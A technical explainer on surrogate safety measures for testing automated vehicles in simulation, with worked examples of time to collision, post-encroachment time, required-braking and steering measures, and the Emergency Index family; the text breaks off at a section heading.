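# Surrogate safety measures for simulated driving: the Emergency Index and other criticality scores

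## What surrogate safety measures are and why simulated tests need them

A surrogate safety measure is a number, calculated from the motion of road users, that stands in for crash risk when no crash has occurred. The simplest measures are times. If a car would hit the van ahead in three seconds at its present speed, the score for that moment is three seconds, and half a second would be much worse. Traffic engineers developed these measures to find dangerous junctions without waiting for people to get hurt. Developers of automated vehicles now calculate the same kind of number from simulated drives, and in their literature it is mostly called a "criticality metric". The input is a set of trajectories, which record each road user's position, speed and direction at every instant.

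### Why counting crashes is not enough

The obvious way to judge a driver, human or machine, is to count crashes per mile. The trouble is how few there are. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how far an automated fleet would have to drive before its record meant much. They started from the American road-death rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of getting through any one mile without a failure, and C is the confidence wanted, then the number of failure-free miles needed is

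n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a minimum, since it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

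The human benchmark has since risen and fallen again. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports 1.38 for 2021 and 1.10 for 2025, close to the figure Kalra and Paddock used. The fleets have grown a great deal. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's lower bound. That is enough to answer some questions. Its vehicles had crashes with serious injury or worse at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. But Waymo still gives no separate comparison for deaths, because the miles are too few for a statistically significant one. The published rates also pool many software releases and describe past driving on public roads, so they are little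 help to an engineer who has a week to choose between two candidate versions of the software.

Simulation makes it easier to test a driving system over many miles, but a competent system avoids nearly all collisions in a simulator too. Suppose it completes 1,000 simulated runs without a collision. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, its collision probability per run is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This assumes the runs are independent random samples of the traffic of interest, which they rarely are in designed test suites. If another version of the software also completes 1,000 runs without a collision, the two versions tie, even if one always stopped with ten metres to spare and the other with ten centimetres.

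The two versions differed only in their trajectories, which the collision count ignores. A ten-second run recorded ten times a second has a hundred instants to score, but the count reduces them to a single "no". *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, notes that if only accidents count as unsafe, the sample is tiny and its variance large, and that including near misses makes the sample bigger. A graded score also lets an automatic search for dangerous scenarios detect whether a small change made a scenario more dangerous, whereas a yes-or-no result usually stays the same.

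### Conflicts, near-crashes and the safety pyramid

The ego vehicle is the vehicle under test. A scenario is a stretch of traffic lasting seconds to minutes, such as a lorry pulling out and the ego vehicle slowing down behind it, and a frame is one instant of a scenario. Criticality is how dangerous the traffic situation is, either at a given frame or over the whole scenario. Westhofen and colleagues define it as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued", but acknowledge that usage varies. They also note that frame scores can always be combined into a scenario score, by taking their minimum, maximum or average, but can't be recovered from it.

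A conflict is an interaction that would end in a collision if both road users kept to their present motion. A near-crash is a conflict that somebody resolved only by a sudden evasive manoeuvre. When a car drifts towards a parked van, for example, the conflict begins once the car's path, extended forwards, runs into the van. It becomes a near-crash if the driver notices late and swerves, but not if the driver notices early and steers gently back.

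Some sources draw these lines differently. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) defines near misses as conflicts severe enough to deserve a safety review, which in practice usually means conflicts that cross a threshold on a surrogate measure. An older convention uses evasive action to identify the conflict itself. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) objects that crashes often happen with no evasive action beforehand and that many evasive actions do not indicate danger. This objection is stronger for driving software than for human drivers, because a system that never detects a pedestrian will not brake, and an analyst who looks only for hard braking will find nothing wrong with the run.

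Researchers commonly arrange these events as a pyramid. The wide base consists of undisturbed passages, in which road users do not affect each other. Above it are interactions, in which they adjust to one another, then conflicts, near-crashes and, at the tip, crashes. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes near-crashes, in which evasion succeeded, from crashes, in which it failed or was not attempted. Crashes are further divided into property damage, injury and death, and the numbers fall quickly with severity. Kalra and Paddock give American rates of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly 174 crashes for each death, before any correction for unreported crashes.

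Anyone who studies the lower layers in order to learn about the tip is making two assumptions.

One assumption is that conflicts and crashes have causes in common. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at signalised intersections, states the usual premise that the two share related failure mechanisms and that conflicts are more frequent. This is plausible when a crash differs from a near-crash only by luck, as when a driver brakes equally late on a wetter road, but less so for crashes in which nobody reacted. A near-crash by definition requires somebody to react, so a collection of near-crashes will under-represent drivers and software that failed to notice the danger.

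The other assumption is that the frequencies are related, so that fewer conflicts go with fewer crashes, ideally in some known ratio. This can fail even when conflicts and crashes share the same causes. A system that brakes faster than any human might have as many conflicts as human drivers but far fewer crashes, so the human ratio would not apply to it. The ratio is not obvious for human drivers either, and the statistical link between conflicts and crashes is a research problem in its own right. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, points out that a great many encounters less than 1.5 seconds from collision end safely, and concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

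### From roadside observers to simulators

Traffic conflict techniques came out of General Motors. *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2023) dates the first ones to the late 1950s, and Westhofen and colleagues credit the company with popularising them in 1968. For decades afterwards, researchers collected most of the data by hand. In the 1970s, they began to measure conflicts instead of just recognising them. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), a paper on extracting conflicts from long traffic videos, still cites the founding documents: John Hayward's 1972 "scale of danger" for near misses, the 1978 analysis of conflicts and collisions by Brian Allen and two co-authors, and Christer Hydén's 1987 thesis on the Swedish conflict technique.

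Once conflicts could be calculated from trajectories, they could be measured in simulated traffic as well as real traffic. In 2003, the US Federal Highway Administration published a report on deriving surrogate measures from traffic simulations, and in 2008 it published one on its Surrogate Safety Assessment Model. *PRISA* (2026) describes the model as taking simulated vehicle trajectories and computing one measure for rear-end conflicts and another for crossing conflicts (both defined below).

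Automated-vehicle tests use the same calculation to study the software that drives the ego vehicle, whereas traffic simulations use it to study the road, with every vehicle following a simplified model of driving. Westhofen and colleagues urge care when using surrogate measures in automated-vehicle tests, because the early measures were designed for analysing human behaviour. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for trajectory datasets, stores precomputed surrogate measures with its recordings, so users can label risky encounters without a human observer.

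### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users touch if neither changes speed or direction. When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind a van travelling at 10, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the TTC is 3 seconds. If the car slows to the van's speed, the TTC becomes infinite because at those speeds they would never touch. Every frame has its own TTC, and analysts often summarise an encounter by the lowest value.

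Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the next one entering it. For example, a cyclist rides across the mouth of a side street as a car is turning into it. If the bicycle's rear wheel clears the patch of road that both of them use, and the car's front bumper reaches that patch 0.8 seconds later, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Calculating PET requires only a record of what happened, not a prediction, so each encounter has one value, which is available only after the event.

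TTC and PET can disagree completely. If the cyclist and the car had both held a steady speed and course throughout, extending their motion from any frame would not have produced a collision. The TTC would always have been infinite, and by the definition given earlier the encounter would not have been a conflict, even though they missed each other by only 0.8 seconds. This is much of the reason the American model uses TTC for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing ones.

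### Extending the present motion

PET needs no prediction, but nearly all other measures extend the present motion into the future and check whether the bodies touch. A program takes a single frame, with each road user's position, heading, speed and size. It moves both bodies forward along their assumed paths and records the first time their outlines overlap. If they don't overlap before some horizon (Liu and colleagues use 10 seconds), there is no collision course. The program repeats this for each frame.

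Accounting for the cars' outlines can determine whether TTC detects a collision. Suppose two cars approach a crossroads at right angles, one eastbound and one northbound, each 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and travelling at 10 metres per second. The centre of the eastbound car is 20 metres from the point where the paths cross, and the centre of the northbound car is 23 metres from it. Treated as points, they reach the crossing at 2.0 and 2.3 seconds, never coincide, and have an infinite TTC. Treated as rectangles, they collide in just under 2 seconds, when the northbound car's front meets the eastbound car's side. Westhofen and colleagues identify this as the reason point-based TTC misses so much at intersections, since two points are hardly ever in the same place at the same time. TTC2D is the version for rectangular bodies moving in a plane.

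The score also depends on the path assumed for each road user. Under the constant-velocity assumption, each one continues straight ahead at its present speed. On a bend, this can put a car's predicted path into oncoming traffic and produce an alarming score for two drivers who are merely following the road. The constant-turn-rate assumption continues the present curve instead, so its prediction is wrong where the bend ends.

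Extending the motion under either assumption shows what would happen if nobody reacted, so a TTC of 2 seconds means that somebody has at most 2 seconds in which to act. The extension isn't a forecast, because road users nearly always do something. Many papers instead try to predict what people will really do. Jiao and colleagues object that these models rely on behaviour staying within the range they describe, while the aggressive or inattentive behaviour that typically precedes a crash falls outside it. A model that has learnt that drivers brake for stopped traffic, for example, will predict braking even when a driver isn't going to brake.

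### Nearness, effort and consequences

A car in a slow queue closing at 2 metres per second on a bumper 4 metres ahead has a TTC of 2 seconds. So does a car on a motorway closing at 20 metres per second on a bumper 40 metres ahead, but hardly anyone would call the two situations equally dangerous.

The two situations are equally close to a collision in time, which is what TTC and PET describe. They differ in evasive effort, the change of motion needed to avoid the collision. If the vehicles ahead hold their speed, the car in the queue needs light, steady braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, and the car on the motorway needs ten times that. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) and the Emergency Index both measure this kind of effort, and the Emergency Index also covers sideways movement. The situations also differ in the consequences of impact. With equal masses and no braking,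 the motorway collision would dissipate a hundred times as much energy, because the energy grows with the square of the closing speed.

The consequences of a collision depend on factors that neither nearness nor effort captures, such as the masses involved and whether one of the parties is a pedestrian. Even actual collisions vary widely in severity. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

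Researchers disagree about whether one score should cover both the likelihood and the severity of a crash. Liu and colleagues say the severity of a conflict reflects both how close it came to a crash and how bad that crash would have been. The Crash Index, one of the measures in Westhofen and colleagues' review, multiplies a modified TTC by a speed-based estimate of severity. Jiao and colleagues hold that every collision should be avoided, and they score only likelihood. A combined score is convenient for ranking, but readers cannot tell from it whether a minor crash was nearly certain or a severe one was unlikely.

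## Choosing between time, braking and steering measures

The motorway car in the earlier example closes at 20 metres per second on a bumper 40 metres ahead. A car in town that closes at 10 metres per second on a bumper 20 metres ahead has the same TTC of 2 seconds, but the motorway driver has to lose twice as much speed in that time, which can decide whether there is a crash on a slippery road. Several measures describe the effort needed, and each depends on an assumption about how the driver avoids the crash.

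### Required braking

The simplest effort measure is DRAC, the constant braking a following vehicle needs to match the leader's speed before contact. If the follower brakes steadily while the leader holds its speed, the gap shrinks by the square of the closing speed divided by twice the braking rate. The braking is just sufficient when that distance equals the whole gap, which gives

DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

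in metres per second squared. The town car needs 100/40 = 2.5 m/s² and the motorway car 400/80 = 5 m/s². DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so among encounters with the same TTC it rises in proportion to the closing speed.

*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) traces DRAC to a 1976 paper by Cooper and Ferguson. Two versions of the formula are now in use. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* uses the one above, but *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) leaves out the factor of two. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023), a method unrelated to *PRISA*, also leaves it out and describes DRAC as the speed difference divided by the closing time. In that version the town car scores 5 m/s² and the motorway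 car 10. These values are still meaningful, because a follower braking that hard would match the leader's speed with half the gap left. But a threshold chosen for one version doesn't apply to the other. The electric-vehicle study counts critical moments at thresholds from 2 to 5 m/s², which correspond to 1 to 2.5 m/s² in the usual version.

DRAC is optimistic because it assumes that the follower brakes at once and the leader doesn't brake. If the follower waits one second, half the gap disappears in both examples and the required braking doubles. If the leader is slowing, its deceleration is added to the required braking, provided it is still moving when the speeds match. With a leader slowing at 2 m/s², the motorway car needs 7 m/s² instead of 5. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), an online catalogue that accompanies the 2022 review, lists this more general form as "required longitudinal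 acceleration".

### Required braking and available grip

A vehicle can achieve a DRAC of 5 m/s² by braking hard on a dry road, but it can't brake that hard on ice, so a collision is unavoidable unless someone steers to avoid it. A vehicle's maximum deceleration is roughly the tyre-road friction coefficient multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, and Westhofen's catalogue lists that product as the point of no return. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (2018) varies the friction with vehicle speed, vehicle type and road surface, and also accounts for the gradient.

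Required braking divided by available braking is the brake threat number, which has no unit. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision. With round figures for the grip on three surfaces, the two cars compare like this:

| Road surface | Braking available | Town car (needs 2.5 m/s²) | Motorway car (needs 5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | about 8 m/s² | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Packed snow | about 3 m/s² | 0.83 | 1.67 |
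| Ice | about 1 m/s² | 2.5 | 5 |

On snow, only the town car can slow down in time, although both cars have the same TTC. On ice, both will hit the vehicle ahead even with full braking, the town car at a closing speed of 7.7 metres per second and the motorway car at 17.9.

De Gelder and colleagues say that DRAC is not a risk measure until someone compares it with braking capacity. That comparison is easy in a simulator, because friction is a setting, but an analyst working from video of real traffic has to estimate friction.

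The crash potential index applies the comparison to a whole scenario. In its simple form, it is the share of time during which DRAC exceeds the braking available. Westhofen's catalogue gives a probabilistic form, in which the available braking follows a normal distribution, to reflect differences in brakes and road surfaces:

crash potential index = average over the scenario of the probability that DRAC exceeds the available braking

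Suppose DRAC stays at 7 m/s² for one second of a ten-second run and is low otherwise. If the available braking averages 8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the probability that DRAC exceeds it during that second is about 16%, and the index for the run is 1.6%. The simple form, with a fixed limit of 8 m/s², would give zero. Because the index is an average over time, it also depends on the length of the recording. The same second in a one-minute run would give an index of about 0.26%, although the danger is identical.

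### Required steering

DRAC and the crash potential index cover braking only. A driver may also steer round the vehicle ahead, and the required lateral acceleration is the smallest sideways acceleration that would do it. If neither vehicle is moving sideways yet,

required lateral acceleration = 2 × (sideways distance still to gain) / TTC²

in metres per second squared. Two cars that are each 1.8 metres wide, one directly behind the other, need 1.8 metres of sideways movement to clear each other. With a TTC of 2 seconds, this takes 0.9 m/s², both in town and on the motorway. So this measure rates the two situations as equal, just as TTC does.

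When the vehicles are not in line, passing on one side takes less sideways movement than passing on the other. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates both options, which it calls "widening" the existing offset and "crossing" to the opposite side. If the leader is 0.6 metres to the left of the follower's line, passing on the right takes 1.2 metres of movement and passing on the left takes 2.4. The easier option requires a lateral acceleration of 0.6 m/s². The paper also adds a safety margin to the required clearance so that the vehicles pass with space between them.

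For vehicles in line, dividing one formula by the other shows that steering needs less acceleration than braking whenever the gap is more than four times the sideways distance, which here means any gap over 7.2 metres, whatever the closing speed. This does not mean that drivers should usually swerve, because the steering formula assumes that there is free space beside the leader and that the car accelerates sideways from the first instant. The car is also still moving across the next lane at 1.8 metres per second when it draws level with the leader, and the driver then has to stop that movement with the same tyres.

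The steer threat number is the lateral acceleration required to avoid a collision divided by the lateral acceleration available. On ice it is about 0.9 for both cars, so in theory they can still steer clear when neither can brake in time. With a safety margin of half a metre it rises to 1.15, so neither car can steer clear by that distance.

Human drivers seldom steer out of a conflict, according to a 1994 literature review cited in Westhofen's catalogue, so a brake threat number above 1 is a better indicator of trouble for a human driver than for software that can swerve. The catalogue also lists a combined required acceleration, the square root of the sum of the squared braking and steering requirements. For the motorway car this is 5.1 m/s², more than either manoeuvre needs alone, even though one of them would be enough. Evasive acceleration avoids this overestimate by taking the smallest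 acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision.

### Time to brake and time to steer

Some developers prefer a result in seconds, which they can compare directly with a reaction time. Time to brake is the time left before full braking comes too late. With a leader at steady speed,

time to brake = TTC − (closing speed) / (2 × available braking)

On the dry road, the driver has 1.4 seconds to react in town and 0.75 seconds on the motorway. A driver who takes one second to react will avoid the collision in town but not on the motorway.

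Time to steer, the equivalent for swerving, is the TTC minus the time a full-grip swerve takes to clear the leader. Assuming 8 m/s² of sideways grip, both cars have 1.3 seconds. Time to react is the largest of the times for the manoeuvres under consideration, which sometimes include accelerating out of the way. It is 1.4 seconds for the town car and 1.3 for the motorway car, so the two situations are about equally urgent if the lane alongside is free. If other traffic blocks that lane, the motorway car has only the 0.75 seconds for braking, and a program that calculates time to react without checking the lane will overstate the time available.

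*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes all these time measures because they classify only vehicles on a collision course as critical. This is a serious limitation in ordinary traffic.

### When the gap is not closing

Two cars are travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second, 3 metres apart. Their closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, just as they would be if the cars were 300 metres apart. Time headway, an older measure, is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, which here is 0.1 seconds. Germany fines drivers for a headway of less than 0.9 seconds, according to Westhofen's catalogue.

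Infinite values are also hard to work with. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) compares a vehicle's risk towards the car ahead with its risk towards the car behind, which is impossible when either TTC is undefined. The paper therefore uses the inverse of TTC, which is zero when the gap is not closing. This makes the comparison possible, but it still gives the tailgater a score of zero.

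Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, measured this blind region on a Nanjing expressway. The follower was no faster than the leader in 51.2% of 745,540 car-following frames. To score these frames, Laughter introduced Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk (CCAR), which is based on what would happen if the leader braked at that moment.

The leader brakes at a fixed rate until it stops. The follower keeps its present acceleration for a reaction time and then brakes as well. (If the follower is already slowing, CCAR sets its acceleration to zero.) A program subtracts the follower's movement from the leader's, adds the result to the present gap, and finds the smallest gap that occurs. The score is

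CCAR = 1 − (smallest projected gap) / (present gap)

on a scale from 0, where the gap never shrinks, to 1, where the vehicles touch. Laughter's central setting has both vehicles braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 second.

Suppose both cars travel at 12 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The leader brakes to a stop in 12 metres. The follower covers 12 metres while its driver reacts and another 12 while braking, which leaves a gap of 3 metres and a score of 0.8. If the follower is accelerating at 1 m/s² when the leader brakes, the gap falls to 0.4 metres and the score rises to 0.97. At 1.5 m/s², they collide. In all three cases, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero at the start.

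Laughter reports that CCAR was above zero in 98.8% of the frames in the blind region. This figure is not very informative, because the gap will shrink in almost any pair if the leader brakes and the follower reacts a second later. A more informative result is that 7.6% of these frames led to a projected collision. But the results depend heavily on the three assumed values. Among all frames that TTC rated as safe, the share with a projected collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4% across 27 combinations of braking rates and reaction time. The recordings contain no crashes to check the score against, although in Laughter's simulations harder acceleration by the follower led to more collisions.

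Earlier measures also assume that the leader brakes. The Potential Index for Collision with Urgent Deceleration, one of the measures in the multi-vehicle comparison, is the distance left between two vehicles after both have braked equally hard to a stop, the follower with a delay. For the pair at a steady 12 metres per second it gives 3 metres, the same gap as CCAR. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) adapts DRAC by assuming that all other vehicles suddenly brake at 3.4 m/s², which gives the same pair a DRAC of 2.0 m/s² instead of zero. CCAR adds the follower's own acceleration, and Laughter acknowledges that the novelty is narrow.

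### Measures for two dimensions

The examples so far have involved one vehicle following another along a straight line. *HERMES* notes that at urban intersections, turning, yielding and pedestrians' changes of path often break TTC's assumptions of constant speed and direction. In *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, Li, Anis and colleagues (2023) compared conventional TTC with a version that models a vehicle's motion in three dimensions. The conventional value could be off by about 20% for TTCs below 1.5 seconds, and by 300% for longer ones.

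TTC2D, which treats vehicles as rectangles, starts from the relative velocity, which is one vehicle's velocity minus the other's. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning Based Microsimulation* (2026) describes the calculation. A program draws a line from every corner of each vehicle along the relative velocity and measures how far it runs before it meets the other vehicle. The shortest of these lengths is the distance to collision, and

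TTC2D = (distance to collision) / (relative speed)

The two cars that approached a crossroads at 10 metres per second, 20 and 23 metres from the crossing point, have a relative speed of 14.1 metres per second and a distance to collision of 28.1 metres, so their TTC2D is 1.99 seconds.

Jiao (2022), in *Two-Dimensional-Time-To-Collision*, published code that computes two-dimensional time-to-collision for a million vehicle pairs in about seven seconds. Jiao warns that the constant-velocity assumption may not suit slow, deliberate interactions. The name "TTC2D" can also mislead, because in Jiao's later code collection, *SSMsOnPlane*, it refers to a different measure by Guo and two co-authors. A single rectangle does not fit the shape of a turning articulated lorry, and *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) addresses that case.

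Jiao's code also extends DRAC by the same logic. DRAC2D is the relative speed squared divided by twice the distance to collision, or 3.6 m/s² at the crossroads. This value is harder to interpret than ordinary DRAC. To bring the relative speed to zero by braking, both cars would have to stop completely, each braking at 2.5 m/s². In practice, one car can let the other pass. If the northbound car brakes at 1.2 m/s², about a third of the DRAC2D value, its front reaches the eastbound car's path just as that car's tail clears it.

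Anticipated collision time (ACT) estimates when the two points on the vehicles that are closest now would meet at the rate they are approaching. The measure, introduced in *Anticipated Collision Time (ACT)*, covers head-on, sideswipe, rear-end and angled collisions. The nearest points are often not the ones that will touch, so ACT can be shorter than TTC2D. At the crossroads, ACT is 1.85 seconds and TTC2D is 1.99. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) illustrate an example in *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)* where ACT is little more than half of TTC2D. They note that this more cautious estimate may be useful in some settings.

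TTC2D and DRAC2D still don't capture cases where the vehicles would narrowly miss. If the northbound car starts farther back, 30 metres from the crossing point, TTC2D becomes infinite. Time advantage covers this case. It is the PET that would result if both road users kept their present speed and course, here 0.37 seconds. Unlike PET, it has a value at every frame before anybody reaches the crossing. PET and time advantage both require paths that cross, so they are of little use when one car is following another.

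### Four encounters in which the measures disagree

Cheng and colleagues compared PET, ACT and the Modified Emergency Index (MEI) on 1,548 encounters between an automated vehicle and another road user, recorded by a test fleet in six cities. MEI is the interaction depth divided by TTC2D, in metres per second, and higher values mean greater danger. They picked out four encounters whose ranks differed widely between the measures. The ranks in brackets are relative to all 1,548 encounters, and the top 1% are the most dangerous.

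| The automated vehicle's encounter | PET | Lowest ACT | Highest MEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left, meets a human-driven car going straight | 2.4 s (top 25%) | 0.75 s (top 1%) | 3.21 m/s (top 1%) |
| Turns right, meets a pedestrian from the right | 2.4 s (top 25%) | 0.60 s (top 1%) | 0.35 m/s (below the median) |
| Goes straight, meets a human-driven car from the right | 8.2 s (safest 1%) | 1.22 s (top 5%) | 0.81 m/s (top 25%) |
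| Goes straight, meets a pedestrian from the left | 0.9 s (top 1%) | 2.99 s (top 50%) | 0.32 m/s (safest 25%) |

In the left turn, the human driver sped up to compete for right of way, then slowed to yield. Yielding made PET longer, so the value of 2.4 seconds partly reflects how well the conflict ended. Both ACT and MEI indicate that the encounter was dangerous, but at different times. MEI peaked 0.2 seconds after the driver began to slow and then fell, while ACT kept shrinking from 2.20 to 0.75 seconds as the vehicles drew closer. MEI is more helpful here for finding the frame where the encounter went wrong.

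The right turn shows most clearly how time and effort measures differ. ACT reached its minimum as the automated vehicle was about to leave the shared area and the pedestrian was preparing to walk behind it. TTC2D was also 0.60 seconds in that frame, so ACT's low value was not caused by its use of the nearest points. The bodies were on course to overlap by only 1.4 millimetres. A shift of 2 millimetres would have changed TTC2D from 0.60 seconds to infinity but barely affected MEI, which was 0.0024 metres per second at that moment.

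The car from the right is a more doubtful case. The automated vehicle left the shared area at 2.2 seconds, and the other car entered it at 10.4 seconds. Cheng and colleagues conclude that PET missed a dangerous encounter, but they note that the dataset doesn't record why the car waited and that a traffic signal may have been the reason. If the driver was always going to stop for a red light, the long PET is right, and ACT and MEI gave a false alarm because they projected the car's motion past the light.

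With the pedestrian from the left, PET was short because the pedestrian entered the shared area 0.9 seconds after the vehicle had left it. The pedestrian walked at a constant speed, and Cheng and colleagues see no actual danger. This is reasonable for the trajectories as they happened, since nobody had to react. PET still shows how small a delay to the vehicle would have put both of them in the same place, which may be useful to a developer concerned about timing errors.

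MEI's designers chose these cases themselves, selecting encounters where the measures disagreed widely, and they judge MEI to be right in all four. The cases explain how the measures disagree, but they can't show how often each is wrong, and the paper calls for quantitative tests against accidents. *EA Paradigm* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later used 658 reconstructed crashes to test evasive acceleration.

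### Matching the measure to the encounter

Since no measure covers every encounter, most practical systems classify the encounter before picking a measure. The widely used traffic simulator SUMO calculates these measures with its *SSM Device*, which records whether an encounter involves following, merging or crossing because the calculation differs between them. *PRISA* uses TTC for following and a predicted PET for crossing traffic and pedestrians. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) pairs PET with a TTC for curved paths so that its findings do not depend on a single indicator.

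Westhofen's catalogue rates TTC, time to brake and time to steer as less than ideal for pedestrians, but PET as suitable for any two road users. The table combines these recommendations with the weaknesses in the examples above.

| Encounter | Suitable measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Following | TTC with DRAC or the brake threat number; headway or CCAR when the gap is not closing | TTC and DRAC miss tailgating at equal speed; CCAR depends on assumed braking and reaction time |
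| Merging | TTC2D with required lateral acceleration, or MEI | Required lateral acceleration assumes free space to steer into |
| Crossing | TTC2D or MEI on a collision course; time advantage or PET for near misses | DRAC2D can overstate the braking needed; PET depends on what the second road user does later |
| Pedestrian | Time advantage or PET, together with MEI or a curved-path TTC | A short PET may need no evasive action; a pedestrian can change direction at once |

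## Calculating the Emergency Index and its successors

MEI suits three of the four kinds of encounter in the table above because it works at any angle of approach. Hao Cheng and co-workers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, introduced the Emergency Index (EI) in a 2025 article in *Transportation Research Part C*, MEI later that year, and the Generalized Emergency Index (GEI) and evasive acceleration (EA) in 2026. EI, MEI and GEI are each the distance by which two bodies would overlap, divided by the time left to remove the overlap. EA is the smallest acceleration that would prevent the collision.

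Calculating EI or MEI requires a single frame, with six numbers for each road user: the two coordinates of its centre, and its speed, heading, length and width.

### Interaction depth

Two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, approach a crossroads at right angles to each other, both at 10 metres per second. Car A is heading east with its centre 20 metres from the crossing point, and car B is heading north with its centre 18 metres from it. With the crossing point as the origin, x pointing east and y pointing north, A is at (−20, 0) and B is at (0, −18).

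A program first subtracts B's position and velocity from A's, which gives a relative position of (−20, 18) metres and a relative velocity of (10, −10) metres per second, a speed of 14.14 metres per second. Seen from B, A starts ahead on the left and approaches along a diagonal line. Whether the cars collide depends on how far that line passes from B's centre and how much space the two cars take up perpendicular to it.

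The distance from B's centre to the line is

sideways distance = |x·v_y − y·v_x| / (relative speed)

where (x, y) is the relative position and (v_x, v_y) the relative velocity. Here it is |200 − 180| / 14.14 = 1.414 metres.

The room a body takes up depends on its angle. If φ is the angle between a car's heading and the relative velocity, then

half-width = (length / 2) · |sin φ| + (width / 2) · |cos φ|

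A car pointing along the direction of relative motion has a half-width of 0.9 metres, and one side-on to it has a half-width of 2.25 metres. Both cars at the crossroads are at 45 degrees to it, so each has a half-width of 2.227 metres. Cheng and colleagues get the same value by measuring each corner's distance from the car's centre, perpendicular to that direction, and taking the largest.

The interaction depth (InDepth) is what remains after subtracting the sideways distance from the two half-widths:

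InDepth = half-width of A + half-width of B − sideways distance

For the two cars it is 2.227 + 2.227 − 1.414 = 3.04 metres. This distance runs diagonally to both roads, so it differs from the distance either car has to shift along its lane. If only A slows down, it has to fall 4.3 metres behind where it would be at its present speed, a delay of 0.43 seconds, for B to pass in front. The formula always gives the smaller of the two distances that would avoid a collision. Letting A go first would take 5.87 metres, also measured perpendicular to the relative motion.

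A negative InDepth means the cars will miss each other. With B 30 metres from the crossing point, InDepth is −2.62 metres, so the strips of ground that the two bodies sweep through in relative motion are 2.62 metres apart.

While both cars hold their speed and course, the diagonal line stays where it is and InDepth doesn't change, so the index rises only because less time is left. A change in InDepth means that at least one car has braked, accelerated or turned, which is why it is useful to plot InDepth separately from the index.

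### The safety margin and the conflict check

Cheng and colleagues add a safety margin to InDepth because vehicles can pass too closely without touching. The margin is the smallest distance between the vehicles that the analyst considers acceptable, and its default value is zero. A margin of half a metre raises InDepth at the crossroads from 3.04 to 3.54 metres, an increase of about a sixth. For two cars that would overlap by only 0.11 metres, the same margin raises InDepth to 0.61 metres, about 5.5 times its original value. The margin therefore has the most influence on scrapes and narrow misses.

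InDepth alone doesn't show whether two cars are approaching or separating. A car pulling away from the one behind it has an InDepth of 1.8 metres, the same as if it were about to be hit. A simple fix is to check the sign of x·v_x + y·v_y, which is negative when the centres are getting closer. At the crossroads it is −380.

*Emergency Index (EI)*, the code for the 2025 article, which Cheng published under the name AutoChengh, includes a conflict detection step that searches around every vehicle at every timestamp and lists the others in potential conflict with it. The default search range is 100 metres. Two cars approaching head-on on a country road at 25 metres per second each close that distance in two seconds, so an analyst who wants earlier scores needs a longer range.

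The MEI code by Cheng and colleagues first tests whether the bodies already overlap. It uses the separating axis theorem: two rectangles are apart if their projections onto some line don't overlap. The check is fast because only the directions of the rectangles' sides need testing. In the MEI paper, the same test removed recorded "collisions" that were errors in the tracking data.

The paper then sorts each frame into one of four levels. A pair that fails the conflict check is a non-conflict, and a pair that passes it is at least a potential conflict. It becomes a critical conflict if InDepth is zero or more and the time left is within a chosen limit (the paper suggests 3 seconds). A crash occurs when the time left reaches zero. All 1,548 urban encounters in the study were on a collision course at some point, so the time limit separated the 501 critical conflicts from the 1,047 potential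 ones.

### Dividing by the time left

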